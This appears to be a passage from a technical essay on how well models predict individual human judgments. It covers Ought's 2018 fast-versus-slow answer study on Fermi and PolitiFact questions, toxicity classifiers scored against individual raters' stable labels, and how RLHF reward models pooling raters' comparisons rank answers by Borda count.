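The researchers first ran a pilot on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. According to Evans's slides, accuracy there rose from 59% for the quickest Fermi answers to 79% for the slowest, and from 56% to 65% for PolitiFact. Slower answers tended to have lower squared error for Fermi but higher squared error for PolitiFact, because participants' confidence on PolitiFact grew more than their accuracy justified. The researchers struggled to design payments that discouraged people from answering 50% every time without tempting them to look up the Fermi answers. For the main study, they used social media to recruit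 volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities, and rewarded them with feedback on how well they did. The raters were therefore enthusiasts rather than a sample of the public.

| | Fermi | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments at all three speeds | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Volunteers | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Median questions per volunteer | 5 | 5 |
| Slow judgments per question, on average | about 2.6 | about 1.5 |

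The last row follows from the others, since a third of the judgments were slow. A typical political statement has one or two slow answers, which are too few to give a model much of a majority to match, and their mean is a rough estimate of the pool average.

Evans and colleagues hid slow labels from the models during training to imitate a project that could collect only a few. Under "light" masking, 10% of question-volunteer pairs kept their slow answer, and under "heavy" masking 3% did. The test set contained only slow answers, drawn at random, so the same people and questions could appear in training. For each test answer, the researchers removed the same volunteer's medium answer from the training data and, four times out of five, the fast answer too.

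If $S$ is the set of question-volunteer pairs in the test and $f(x,u)$ is the prediction for volunteer $u$ on question $x$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,u)\in S}\big(h(x,u,T)-f(x,u)\big)^2.$$

In the earlier analysis of squared error, the model gave one prediction per item, and the best one was the pool average. Here the prediction can also depend on the volunteer, so the best prediction is the average answer that volunteer would give if asked repeatedly. The study could therefore, in principle, have shown that a model had learned individual verdicts.

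### The scores

The table gives the mean squared error on slow answers, where lower is better.

| Model | Fermi: unmasked | Light | Heavy | PolitiFact: unmasked | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Linear neural filtering | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
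| Neural filtering | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The first four models are forms of collaborative filtering. Nearest neighbours relies on similar cases, while singular value decomposition (SVD) describes each question and each volunteer with a few numbers fitted to all the answers. Both treat one volunteer's answers at three speeds as if they came from three separate people. The neural versions learn how answers change with time, and the linear one restricts that change to a straight line.

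Hierarchical regression is much cruder. It pools everyone's answers to a question, fits a trend over time, and ignores the question's wording and who gave each answer. Yet among the models without access to the truth, it was best or tied for best in five of the six columns and 0.002 behind SVD in the sixth. Using information about who was answering gave the more elaborate models no clear advantage over it.

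None of these models did very well on PolitiFact. Hierarchical regression's error there was only about 10% lower than that of always guessing 50%, compared with 29% lower on Fermi. The two neural models were about as bad as always guessing 50% on Fermi.

Hiding 97% of the slow labels raised hierarchical regression's error on PolitiFact by only 0.004. This is weak evidence that fast labels can replace slow ones, because the model wasn't very accurate to begin with and the fast answers were already similar to the slow ones. Evans and colleagues didn't report a score for repeating the volunteer's fast answer, so we can't tell how well that answer alone predicts the slow one.

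Two of the researchers, Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, also tried to predict slow answers by hand from the training data. In a 2018 progress update, Ought reported that the pair did about as well as a simple model and found the task very challenging. This is some evidence that the algorithms weren't missing a pattern that people could easily see.

### A model that knows the truth

The "clairvoyant" model predicts that every volunteer will give the correct answer with full confidence. Anyone with full information and sound reasoning would answer a Fermi question that way, so the model is about as close as a real study can get to the reflective predictor of the 100-question test. It scored much worse than always guessing 50%.

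To see why, let $c$ be the probability that a volunteer gave to the correct answer. The clairvoyant model's squared error is $(1-c)^2$, and the error of a 50% guess is $(0.5-c)^2$. The difference between their average errors is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-c)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(0.5-c)^2\big]=0.75-\mathbb{E}[c].$$

Stating the truth with full confidence therefore scores worse than a constant 50% whenever the volunteers' average probability on the correct answer is below 75%. For PolitiFact, the gap in the table is $0.242-0.137=0.105$, so the average must have been 10.5 points below that threshold, or about 64.5%. For Fermi, the gap of 0.078 gives about 67.2%.

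We can now divide each score into the distance between the model's stated confidence and the volunteers' average, and the scatter of their answers around that average:

| | Distance from the average | Scatter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, clairvoyant | 0.126 | 0.116 | 0.242 |
| PolitiFact, always 50% | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.137 |
| Fermi, clairvoyant | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.216 |
| Fermi, always 50% | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.138 |

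The scatter is the same for both models, so the clairvoyant model scores worse than the 50% guess entirely because of its overconfidence, which accounts for about half of its total error. The "clairvoyant mean" also uses the correct answer, but it removes this overconfidence by predicting the average probability that volunteers gave to true statements or to false ones, whichever applies. Its scores of 0.112 and 0.111 are close to the error from scatter alone.

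Even after we correct for overconfidence, the score doesn't measure truth. Both clairvoyant models have the same information, including whether the statement about Ohio's jobs is true. If it is true, the hedged model still predicts about 65% because the volunteers were unsure. It gets the better score by forecasting their answers instead of reporting the truth.

The Fermi results are even clearer. Hierarchical regression, which had no access to the correct answers, scored 0.098, while the hedged clairvoyant model scored 0.111. Other volunteers' answers to the same question predicted a person's answer better than the truth did. The data also contained some misleading questions, on which the volunteers' average squared error was above 0.25, worse than answering 50%. There can't have been many, since Evans and colleagues say that volunteers were rarely anti-correlated with the truth. With so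 few answers per question, one person's confident mistake could also put a question in this group.

On PolitiFact, the hedged model beat every other model. Knowing the truth helps to predict the judgments of people who are right more often than not. Evans and colleagues concluded that a strong language and reasoning model could improve the predictions by working out the correct answers. The language models they tried in 2018 overfitted their small dataset. A current model would probably do far better, but the improvement could come entirely from knowing the facts and estimating how unsure volunteers are.

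The clairvoyant score also shows how accurate the volunteers were. Squared error is symmetric, so the clairvoyant model's error in predicting the volunteers' answers equals the volunteers' own error in judging the truth. For the slow PolitiFact answers, the volunteers had up to eight minutes and a search engine, and they were trying to improve their judgment. Their average squared error was 0.242, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

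How badly they did depends on what we count as the truth. The PolitiFact answers were themselves slow judgments by professional fact-checkers, so in the notation used here, the clairvoyant model outputs $h(x,u,t)$ for a different person $u$ and a much larger $t$. Some of the 0.242 could come from the fact-checkers' mistakes, or from different standards for a claim like "Charlie Crist is embroiled in a fraud case". Evans and colleagues didn't try to model the fact-checker as one more judge. The Fermi answers are more reliable, because the researchers calculated them.

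### Why the data could not support claims about individuals

Evans and colleagues were disappointed that fast and slow answers were so alike. Volunteers often began at 50% and became more confident in one direction, but those who started confident seldom changed their minds. Slow answers were more accurate on average, though by less than the researchers had hoped. When deliberation changes answers so little, a model can predict slow answers well by learning people's first impressions.

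They also couldn't tell differences in skill between volunteers from luck. They ranked the Fermi volunteers by accuracy on a random half of their answers and checked whether the ranking held on the other half. The ranking didn't hold well enough to rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally accurate.

This second problem prevents any claim that a model had learned an individual's verdict. To see why, write volunteer $u$'s recorded answer as

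$$y=a(x)+d(x,u)+e,$$

where $d(x,u)$ is the lasting difference between her usual answer and the pool average, and $e$ is how far she happened to be from her usual answer that day. Suppose Alice gives 0.9 to a question and Bob gives 0.5. They may both hold steady views and repeat these answers next week. A model that predicts 0.7 for each of them has then failed to learn either verdict. Alternatively, both may waver between 0.5 and 0.9, so that either could have given either answer. In that case 0.7 is the best possible prediction for both, and neither has a verdict to learn. The recorded answers and the model's squared error of 0.04 are identical in the two cases.

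Asking Alice and Bob again would settle which case we are in, but each volunteer gave only one slow answer per question. Collaborative filtering offered another test, because if Alice's answers to other questions helped to predict this one, she must have had some lasting tendencies. The collaborative filtering models did no better overall than hierarchical regression, which didn't use a person's other answers. The volunteers may still have differed in lasting ways, since the models had a median of only five questions per person to learn from.

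Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analysed data with the missing repetition, in which about 2,000 Americans answered the same survey questions twice, a median of roughly four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that 61.2% of the remaining variance was stable and 38.8% was noise. So people did have individual verdicts on many of these questions, but a single round of answers could not have shown how much of the variation those verdicts explained.

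Their results also show a limit of the ranking test. A person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others made up only 6.4 percentage points of the stable part. The other 54.8 points were specific to a person and a question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. A test of whether some volunteers are more accurate overall could miss most of this kind of difference. We can't apply these percentages to the 2018 study, because the survey asked about things like economic preferences and support for policies, and guesses about a whale's weight may be less stable.

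Ahn and colleagues then tested language models given descriptions of the participants. In this dataset, the model's predictions explained 5.28% of the variance around the question averages, or about 9% of the stable variance. In all four of their datasets, the average of the other participants' answers predicted a person's answers better than the language model did. Similarly, hierarchical regression had matched or beaten models given the identity of the person answering.

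A simple regression trained on other people's answers to the same question, using the records behind the descriptions, explained 15.35%, so the models weren't failing only because the participants were unpredictable. Fine-tuning a language model on human answers made it worse at capturing what was specific to a person and a question, though in one dataset it brought the spread of predictions much closer to the human spread.

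### What a better dataset would need

Evans and colleagues proposed several remedies.

- The task should require more thinking and research, and each bit of extra work should improve the answer slightly. If more effort is unlikely to help, people won't make it.
- Each person should answer many more questions, with practice at the start and wording that leaves less room for confusion.
- Answers should carry more information. Volunteers chose from 20 probabilities, and their answers to true statements mostly fell between 60% and 100%. Numbers, multiple categories or written reviews would give a model more to predict, but would also make the prediction harder.
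- Some questions should have no official answer. The researchers had started a third task that asked scientists how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own research, but too few volunteers took part.
- The dataset should contain far more questions, perhaps millions, mostly with fast answers. The best models of 2018 depended on other people's answers to the same question, so they had nothing to go on when a question was new.
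- Researchers could record the steps of people's deliberation, such as their reasoning and web searches.

The list leaves out asking some people the same question again after a delay, which any claim about individual verdicts would require.

Ought did not build the improved dataset. In its update, Ought described the project as a lot of labour, including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, for relatively little scientific gain. It put the work on hold until it could use data from its own research on splitting hard questions into small pieces. Results on stand-in tasks such as Fermi and PolitiFact might not have carried over to that research.

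Later researchers have filled some of the gaps. Salikutluk and Jäkel (2025), in *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, gave ten German students 30 seconds for a gut answer to questions such as how many people in Dhaka use a smartphone, then up to eight minutes to research each question. They chose questions whose answers weren't directly available online and recorded the students' searches, calculations and spoken thoughts. Students gave numbers instead of probabilities, which left plenty of room to improve. After the researchers corrected for misread questions and slips, the second answer was closer to the truth in 63% of trials. The share of underestimates fell from 80% to 54%, so deliberation removed much of the students' shared tendency to guess too low.

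This comes closer to the task Evans and colleagues wanted, though they also needed fast answers to help predict slow ones. The size of a student's first error correlated only weakly with the size of the second (0.26), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Ten students answering six questions each provide too little data to train a model, and the experiment collected each deliberated answer only once.

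Deliberative polls could supply slow judgments on policy questions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, in which organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials, let them discuss the issues and question experts, and then poll them again. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tests language models with a similar comparison, giving people and simulated respondents the same questions and briefing. On questions about outgroups, people's views became more moderate after the briefing, while those of GPT-5.1's simulated respondents moved in the opposite direction. A model can therefore give plausible first opinions but wrongly predict how people would revise them. Researchers would also need to poll the same people a third time to separate lasting changes from noise.

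The 2018 results support the claim that a model can partly predict the pool average, with modest success on Fermi and very little on PolitiFact. Evans and colleagues didn't score their models against majority labels, and had too few slow answers per question to do it well. They also could not separate individual verdicts from noise. On Fermi, the clairvoyant model was the closest to reflective conclusions, but it had the worst score.

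## Toxicity classifiers scored against individual raters

Toxicity classifiers help websites decide which comments to remove or send to a moderator. Google's Jigsaw unit released a popular dataset for training them, with 1.8 million comments that four to ten raters each marked as toxic or not. Developers usually reduce these answers to a majority label, and the best published model has an ROC AUC of 0.95 against it. This means the model has a 95% chance of ranking a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, compared with 50% for guessing.

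If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, a classifier that flags it gets full credit, even though four would object. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, therefore asked how often a classifier agrees with individual raters. They didn't want to penalise the classifier for a rater's lapse of attention, so they had to separate raters' stable answers from occasional inconsistencies. The 2018 study couldn't do this because its volunteers gave one slow answer per question, but the Jigsaw dataset contains 100,696 repeated labels from raters who judged the same comment more than once.

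The raters labeled quickly, without deliberating. A stable answer in this dataset is therefore one rater's verdict for a small $T$, and the same rater might answer differently after an hour's thought.

### From repeated labels to stable answers

Gordon and colleagues try to estimate each rater's *primary label*, the answer she would give most often if she judged the same comment many times, attentively and without remembering her earlier answers. The primary label is a yes-or-no version of the individual verdict.

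They begin with how often raters contradict themselves. Suppose a rater departs from her primary label with probability $p_{\text{flip}}$, independently each time. Her two labels for a comment differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

$$D = 2p_{\text{flip}}(1-p_{\text{flip}}), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2}.$$

Few comments had enough repeated labels for a separate estimate, so Gordon and colleagues pooled comments with similar splits among raters. Where 55% to 60% of the labels were "toxic", raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a $p_{\text{flip}}$ of 0.176.

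The next step is to correct the split. Let $p(x)$ be the share of "toxic" labels that comment $x$ received, and $p^*(x)$ the share of raters whose primary label is "toxic". The recorded "toxic" labels come from raters who hold that view and didn't slip, and from raters who hold the opposite view and did:

$$p(x) = p^*(x)(1-p_{\text{flip}}) + (1-p^*(x))\,p_{\text{flip}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)-p_{\text{flip}}}{1-2p_{\text{flip}}}.$$

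For a comment that six of ten raters called toxic, this is $(0.6-0.176)/(1-0.352)$, or about 0.65. The correction increases the majority, but 35% of raters still hold the minority view. If slips are common enough to explain every minority label, the method sets the minority's share to zero and returns the majority label.

Finally, they draw ten labels per comment from the corrected split and score the classifier against all ten with any standard metric. The classifier gives only one answer per comment, so it can't match every label when the raters disagree.

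The method estimates how many raters hold each stable answer, without identifying them. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can predict a particular rater's verdict.

Gordon and colleagues could check the correction on 577 comments for which at least one rater had given three or more labels. They took that rater's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed 27.4% of the gap between a classifier's measured accuracy and its accuracy on those primary labels, and 35.5% of the corresponding gap in ROC AUC.

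### How far the scores fell

Gordon and colleagues first scored an "oracle" that always gives the majority label, so its score against majority labels is perfect by definition. The table shows its scores against individual raters, before and after the correction for slips.

| Task | Metric | Recorded individual labels | Estimated stable answers | Source of the slip estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
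| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 | Repeated labels |
| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% | Statistical model |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | Repeated labels |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% | Statistical model |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% | Statistical model |

On the toxicity task, the oracle's precision was 0.774, so when the majority called a comment toxic, about 77% of stable answers agreed. Its recall was 0.494, so just over half of all stable "toxic" answers were about comments that the majority considered acceptable. A website that followed the majority perfectly would overrule those answers.

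Gordon and colleagues also tested a real classifier, using a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 against stable answers, and its recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499. Its precision was already low and barely changed, from 0.527 to 0.514. The classifier's ROC AUC against stable answers was only 0.008 below the oracle's, so learning the majority label more accurately would barely have increased its agreement with individuals.

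The oracle's scores are an upper limit for accuracy but not for every metric, though Gordon and colleagues describe them as the highest any classifier could reach. The real classifier's recall was slightly higher than the oracle's, and a classifier that flagged everything would have a recall of 1. A model that scored comments by the share of raters who object could also beat a yes-or-no oracle on ROC AUC.

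The table also shows how much of the disagreement came from slips. On Jigsaw, correcting for slips recovered 0.037 of the 0.303 the oracle had lost, or about 12%. It recovered 2% of the loss on adult content and 77% on ambiguous words, where the loss was very small. By this estimate, raters on the toxicity task disagreed mostly because they held different stable views.

The estimates for the three tasks without repeated labels are less certain. For those, Gordon and colleagues used singular value decomposition, one of the methods from the 2018 study, to predict each rater's labels from everyone's answers, and counted the failed predictions as slips. This method can therefore count a rater's steady opinion as a slip if no other rater shares it. On Jigsaw, it gave an average slip rate of 0.163, compared with 0.122 from repeated labels, and raised the oracle's ROC AUC to 0.806. On adult content,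 it gave a slip rate of 0.226, about four times the 0.054 from repeated labels.

### Noise or difference of opinion

Researchers usually take the majority label because they treat disagreement as error, which should average out with enough raters. The Jigsaw estimates give this view some support, since about one label in eight was not the answer its rater would usually give.

Many researchers now argue that much of the disagreement on tasks like this reflects real differences between people. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, cite earlier work in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes a similar finding, that African American and LGBTQ raters considered comments more toxic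 than a control pool did. On this view, a majority vote removes information and can add noise. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues give the example of two posts that contain the same phrase. If different raters judge each post, one may be labelled hate speech and the other not, even though every rater was consistent.

Repeated labelling can test some of these explanations. Suppose 20% of the labels on a comment are "toxic". This could mean that every rater's stable answer is "not toxic" but each slips 20% of the time, or that one rater in five firmly believes the comment is toxic and nobody slips. A single round of labels, as in the 2018 study, can't distinguish these cases. If we ask everyone again, raters will contradict themselves 32% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

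But a rater can change her answer without being careless. Gordon and colleagues point out that a fact-checker who does so may have focused on a different part of the article, and might accept either decision. Their metric still gives a classifier no credit for matching the answer she gives less often.

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, give some evidence that people do treat such mistakes more leniently. They showed 225 participants the output of invented classifiers, three of which were right 73% of the time. Participants thought a classifier was more accurate if it made its mistakes on sentences that were hard to classify. The sentences were about shopping for a laptop or a jacket, so people may be less forgiving when a classifier gets an insult wrong.

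The formula for $p_{\text{flip}}$ also assumes that a rater's second label comes from the same process as her first. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Two raters scored texts for how subjective they were, then scored 250 of them again. Each rater's new scores correlated only moderately with her earlier ones, and less than they did with the other rater's new scores (0.678). The raters may have converged on a shared understanding of the task. But the researchers had deliberately included texts on which the two first disagreed strongly, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme on a second try, which could also have brought the raters' scores closer together.

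Memory could cause the opposite problem, since a rater who remembers her first label may repeat it and look more stable than she is. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) measured how often a rater gives *similar* comments the same label, which is less vulnerable to this problem. The rate was about 91% for raters using a single label, but the raters were a five-person research team and the paper draws no statistical conclusions from this figure.

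Few projects collect the data to check any of this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported whether raters agreed with their own earlier labels. One practitioner interviewed for the paper thought such checks were especially important for subjective tasks, because a rater's understanding of the category changes as she works.

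### Models that predict each rater

If raters hold different stable views, a model needs to distinguish between them to predict their individual labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues started with BERT, a language model that converts a post into a list of 768 numbers, and added a separate output layer, or *head*, for each rater. A rater's labels train her own head and the BERT layers that all the heads share. Her head can therefore learn her rating habits, while the shared layers learn to represent posts from everyone's labels.

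They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had labeled the posts for hate speech, about three to a post. The baseline had a single head trained on majority labels. Scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. The majority vote of the 18 heads predicted the majority label better than the baseline did, scoring 59.5 against 57.3. Eighteen entirely separate models scored only 53.5, probably because each was trained only on the posts that one rater had labeled.

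On a second dataset, where 82 raters had marked Reddit posts for six emotions, the heads beat the baseline on two of the six. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, the heads beat it on four, but the two models' ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

These comparisons use the majority label. On individual labels from Gab, the heads scored 63.2, but Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did not score the baseline on the same labels, so we can't tell how much better the heads did than a model that gives everyone the majority answer.

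*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) uses descriptions of the raters instead of a separate output head for each rater. Its model takes a comment and a few sentences about the rater's demographics, experiences and opinions of online content. In its dataset, five raters scored each comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), and each rater scored about 20 comments. A second model predicts which groups a comment targets, so that the system can estimate how raters from those groups would score it. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, this second model identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time.

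The baseline takes only the comment as input and predicts its average rating. The gains are reductions in mean absolute error, the average distance between a prediction and the true value.

| What the model predicts | Baseline error | Error with descriptions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's score | 0.88 | 0.69 | 22% |
| Variance among a comment's raters | 1.16 | 0.78 | 33% |
| One score from a member of the targeted group | 0.89 | 0.73 | 18% |
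| Variance among members of the targeted group | 1.69 | 1.22 | 28% |

The 22% and 33% gains are for all raters, and those for the targeted group are somewhat smaller. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of this group are usually well placed to judge whether a comment is harmful, since they would suffer the harm and have relevant experience. Their argument is about whose verdict should count, which a lower prediction error can't settle. Errors also differed greatly between groups of raters, and the average error for transgender raters, for example, was above 1.24.

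The baseline was also not very demanding. Average absolute error is lowest when a model predicts the median rather than the mean. If five raters give 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, predicting the mean of 0.8 gives an average error of 1.28, while predicting 0 gives 0.8. A model that predicted medians from the text alone might have achieved part of the 22%. A model that sees only the text gives all five raters the same score, so its predictions have no variance across raters. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that a single model trained directly to predict disagreement did about as well as their separate heads, so predicting disagreement may not require predicting each rater's label.

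The best evidence that a model can learn about individual raters comes from tests of *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022), which models every rater in a dataset and lets a developer choose whose predicted votes count. Fleisig and colleagues report that on their dataset, this model had an error of 0.81 when it knew only raters' demographics and 0.61 when it also knew which rater was which. Raters therefore had predictable habits that their demographics didn't capture. However, adding identity codes to Fleisig and colleagues' own model made it worse, perhaps because a language model makes poor use of an arbitrary code. In a field test of *Jury Learning*, the juries that practitioners assembled changed 14% of the outcomes.

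### Evaluation under disagreement in 2025 and 2026

Evaluations increasingly score predictions of the pool's answers separately from predictions of individual raters' answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with one task for predicting the distribution of raters' labels and another for predicting a particular rater's label; neither involves predicting the majority label. According to *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), the organisers scored yes-or-no datasets by measuring the distance between the predicted and recorded distributions in the first task and by counting wrong predictions in the second. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that language models given a few examples in the prompt could predict individual raters' labels effectively, and that combining those predictions gave competitive estimates of the distribution.

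Tao and colleagues go further and define an item's "true label" as a random draw from the distribution of raters' answers. They adjusted models' confidence to match that distribution on four benchmarks, two of which had simulated raters. The resulting gap between confidence and agreement with a random rater was 55% to 87% smaller than with the standard correction fitted to majority labels. Using one randomly drawn label per item worked as well as using the full distribution.

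Bonagiri and colleagues also say that disagreement is a signal, but they use it to estimate one correct level for each item. One of their tests uses conversations that eight raters scored for abuse. If one rater regularly finds more abuse than the others, the method treats her as strict and adjusts for it. Tao and colleagues would instead count her answers as part of the target. Neither approach separates a rater's slips from her stable opinions.

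### The mistakes Alice would repeat

The toxicity results show that a model can learn the majority label well and still differ from many individual raters. The evidence that models learn individual verdicts is weaker, because Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues and Fleisig and colleagues scored their predictions against single recorded labels, some of which are slips. At Jigsaw's average slip rate, a model that perfectly predicted raters' stable answers would still miss about 12% of such labels. A better test would be to ask the same raters again and score a per-rater model against the answers they repeat.

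Suppose a model passes that test for Alice and matches her stable answer to every comment. One comment ends with the number 88, which neo-Nazis use as code for "Heil Hitler". Alice takes it for a birth year and marks the comment as not toxic. She would give the same answer each time she was asked, so it counts as a stable opinion under repeated labelling, and the model correctly predicts it. If someone told her what the number meant, she would say "toxic", but a model that already gave that answer would be marked wrong.

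## Reward models trained on raters' comparisons

The toxicity raters judged one comment at a time. Chatbot developers more often show a rater two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then use the scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

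*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect raters' comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Newer methods, such as rewarding answers that a program can check, supplement RLHF, which mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Developers have no answer key for these qualities, so they judge a reward model largely by how well it predicts raters' choices.

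### From choices to scores

Raters record choices, not scores, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the *Bradley-Terry model*. If answers $i$ and $j$ have scores $R_i$ and $R_j$, the probability that a rater chooses $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

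Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of raters who choose $i$ over $j$. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising

$$L=-\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log P(i\succ j).$$

In practice, a neural network computes each score from the text of the prompt and the answer, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen. A standard reward model pools all raters' choices, and its input doesn't identify who made each one. If Alice prefers one answer and Bob the other, the fitted scores are the same as if one person had picked each answer half the time. The per-rater models used for toxicity avoid this.

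### What the pooled scores measure

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, including the rater's identity, the criterion she was applying, and any lapse of attention. The paper proves that when comparisons with hidden context are pooled, the model's scores rank answers by their *Borda count* rather than by their average value to the raters. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers.

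We can see why from the condition that the best-fitting scores satisfy. For every answer $i$,

$$\sum_{j\neq i}P(i\succ j)=\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}.$$

The left side is how often the model predicts $i$ will win against the other answers, and the right side is how often it actually wins. Dividing the right side by the number of other answers gives the Borda count. An answer with a higher score always has a larger left side, so the answer with the highest Borda count also has the highest score.

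Suppose a tenant who is behind on the rent asks a chatbot how to get more time to pay. The chatbot could write a letter to the landlord, list steps to take, or refer the tenant to a lawyer. Six of ten raters rank the letter first, the steps second and the referral last. The other four worry that a letter could be used against the tenant, so they rank the steps first, the referral second and the letter last.

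| Answer | Preferred to letter | Preferred to steps | Preferred to referral | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Steps | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Referral | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

Six raters like the letter best, and it beats each of the other answers in a vote, but the steps get the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters would choose the steps over the letter, when only 40% do. It is wrong because one score per answer can't reproduce the percentages for all three pairs, and the steps' unanimous win over the referral raises their score.

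The result also depends on which answers the developers include. If they drop the referral, which nobody likes best, the letter beats the steps 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. The six raters could achieve the same result by falsely claiming to like the steps least, which would make the Borda counts 0.60 for the letter, 0.50 for the referral and 0.40 for the steps. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand how a developer uses their choices can have a reason to misreport them.

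Comparing the Borda winner with the answer of highest average value requires knowing how strongly the raters hold their preferences. Suppose the six value the letter at 10, the steps at 2 and the referral at 0, while the four value the steps at 5, the referral at 4 and the letter at 3. The letter then has the highest average value, 7.2 against 3.2 for the steps. Now suppose the six have only mild preferences, valuing the letter at 6, the steps at 5 and the referral at 4, while the four value the steps at 10, the referral at 9 and the letter at 0. The steps now have the highest average, 7.0 against 3.6 for the letter. Every rater makes the same choices in both cases, so no method can determine from the choices alone which answer has the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general, even for unlimited comparisons.

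Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. A few users badly need that information. Because comparisons don't record how much each user cares, the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. The researchers add that giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always better, since catering to whoever has the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

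Pooling is less of a problem when the hidden context affects all answers alike. The scores still rank answers by average value if the amounts by which raters' valuations differ from the average are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. Random slips might meet this condition, but a dispute over whether a letter is risky doesn't, because it affects the letter more than the other answers.

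The theorem also assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value. A real reward model has to generalise from a limited number of comparisons, so it only approximates the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a small simulation in which some options had a value that was either very high or zero, depending on an unrecorded coin flip. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, by which an option of this kind with an average value of 1.0 ties with a safe option worth 0.45.

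### Comparisons as considered judgments

The Borda result describes how a reward model combines choices, but not whether those choices are worth learning from. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, offers one answer from moral philosophy. The paper compares the training of language models with reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting judgments and principles until they fit. In this comparison, the raw text that a model first learns from corresponds to people's unfiltered moral reactions. Raters' comparisons and the example answers that developers select correspond to *considered judgments*, the reactions that remain after unreliable ones are filtered out. The chatbot's learned behaviour corresponds to moral principles, and its written rules correspond to background theories.

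The filter is supposed to remove judgments made in haste, under duress, out of self-interest or through errors in thinking. Some annotation projects probably meet part of this standard. A rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question usually has nothing to gain from favoring either, and may have guidelines and enough time to read both answers. Comparing two concrete texts should also be easier than judging an abstract principle.

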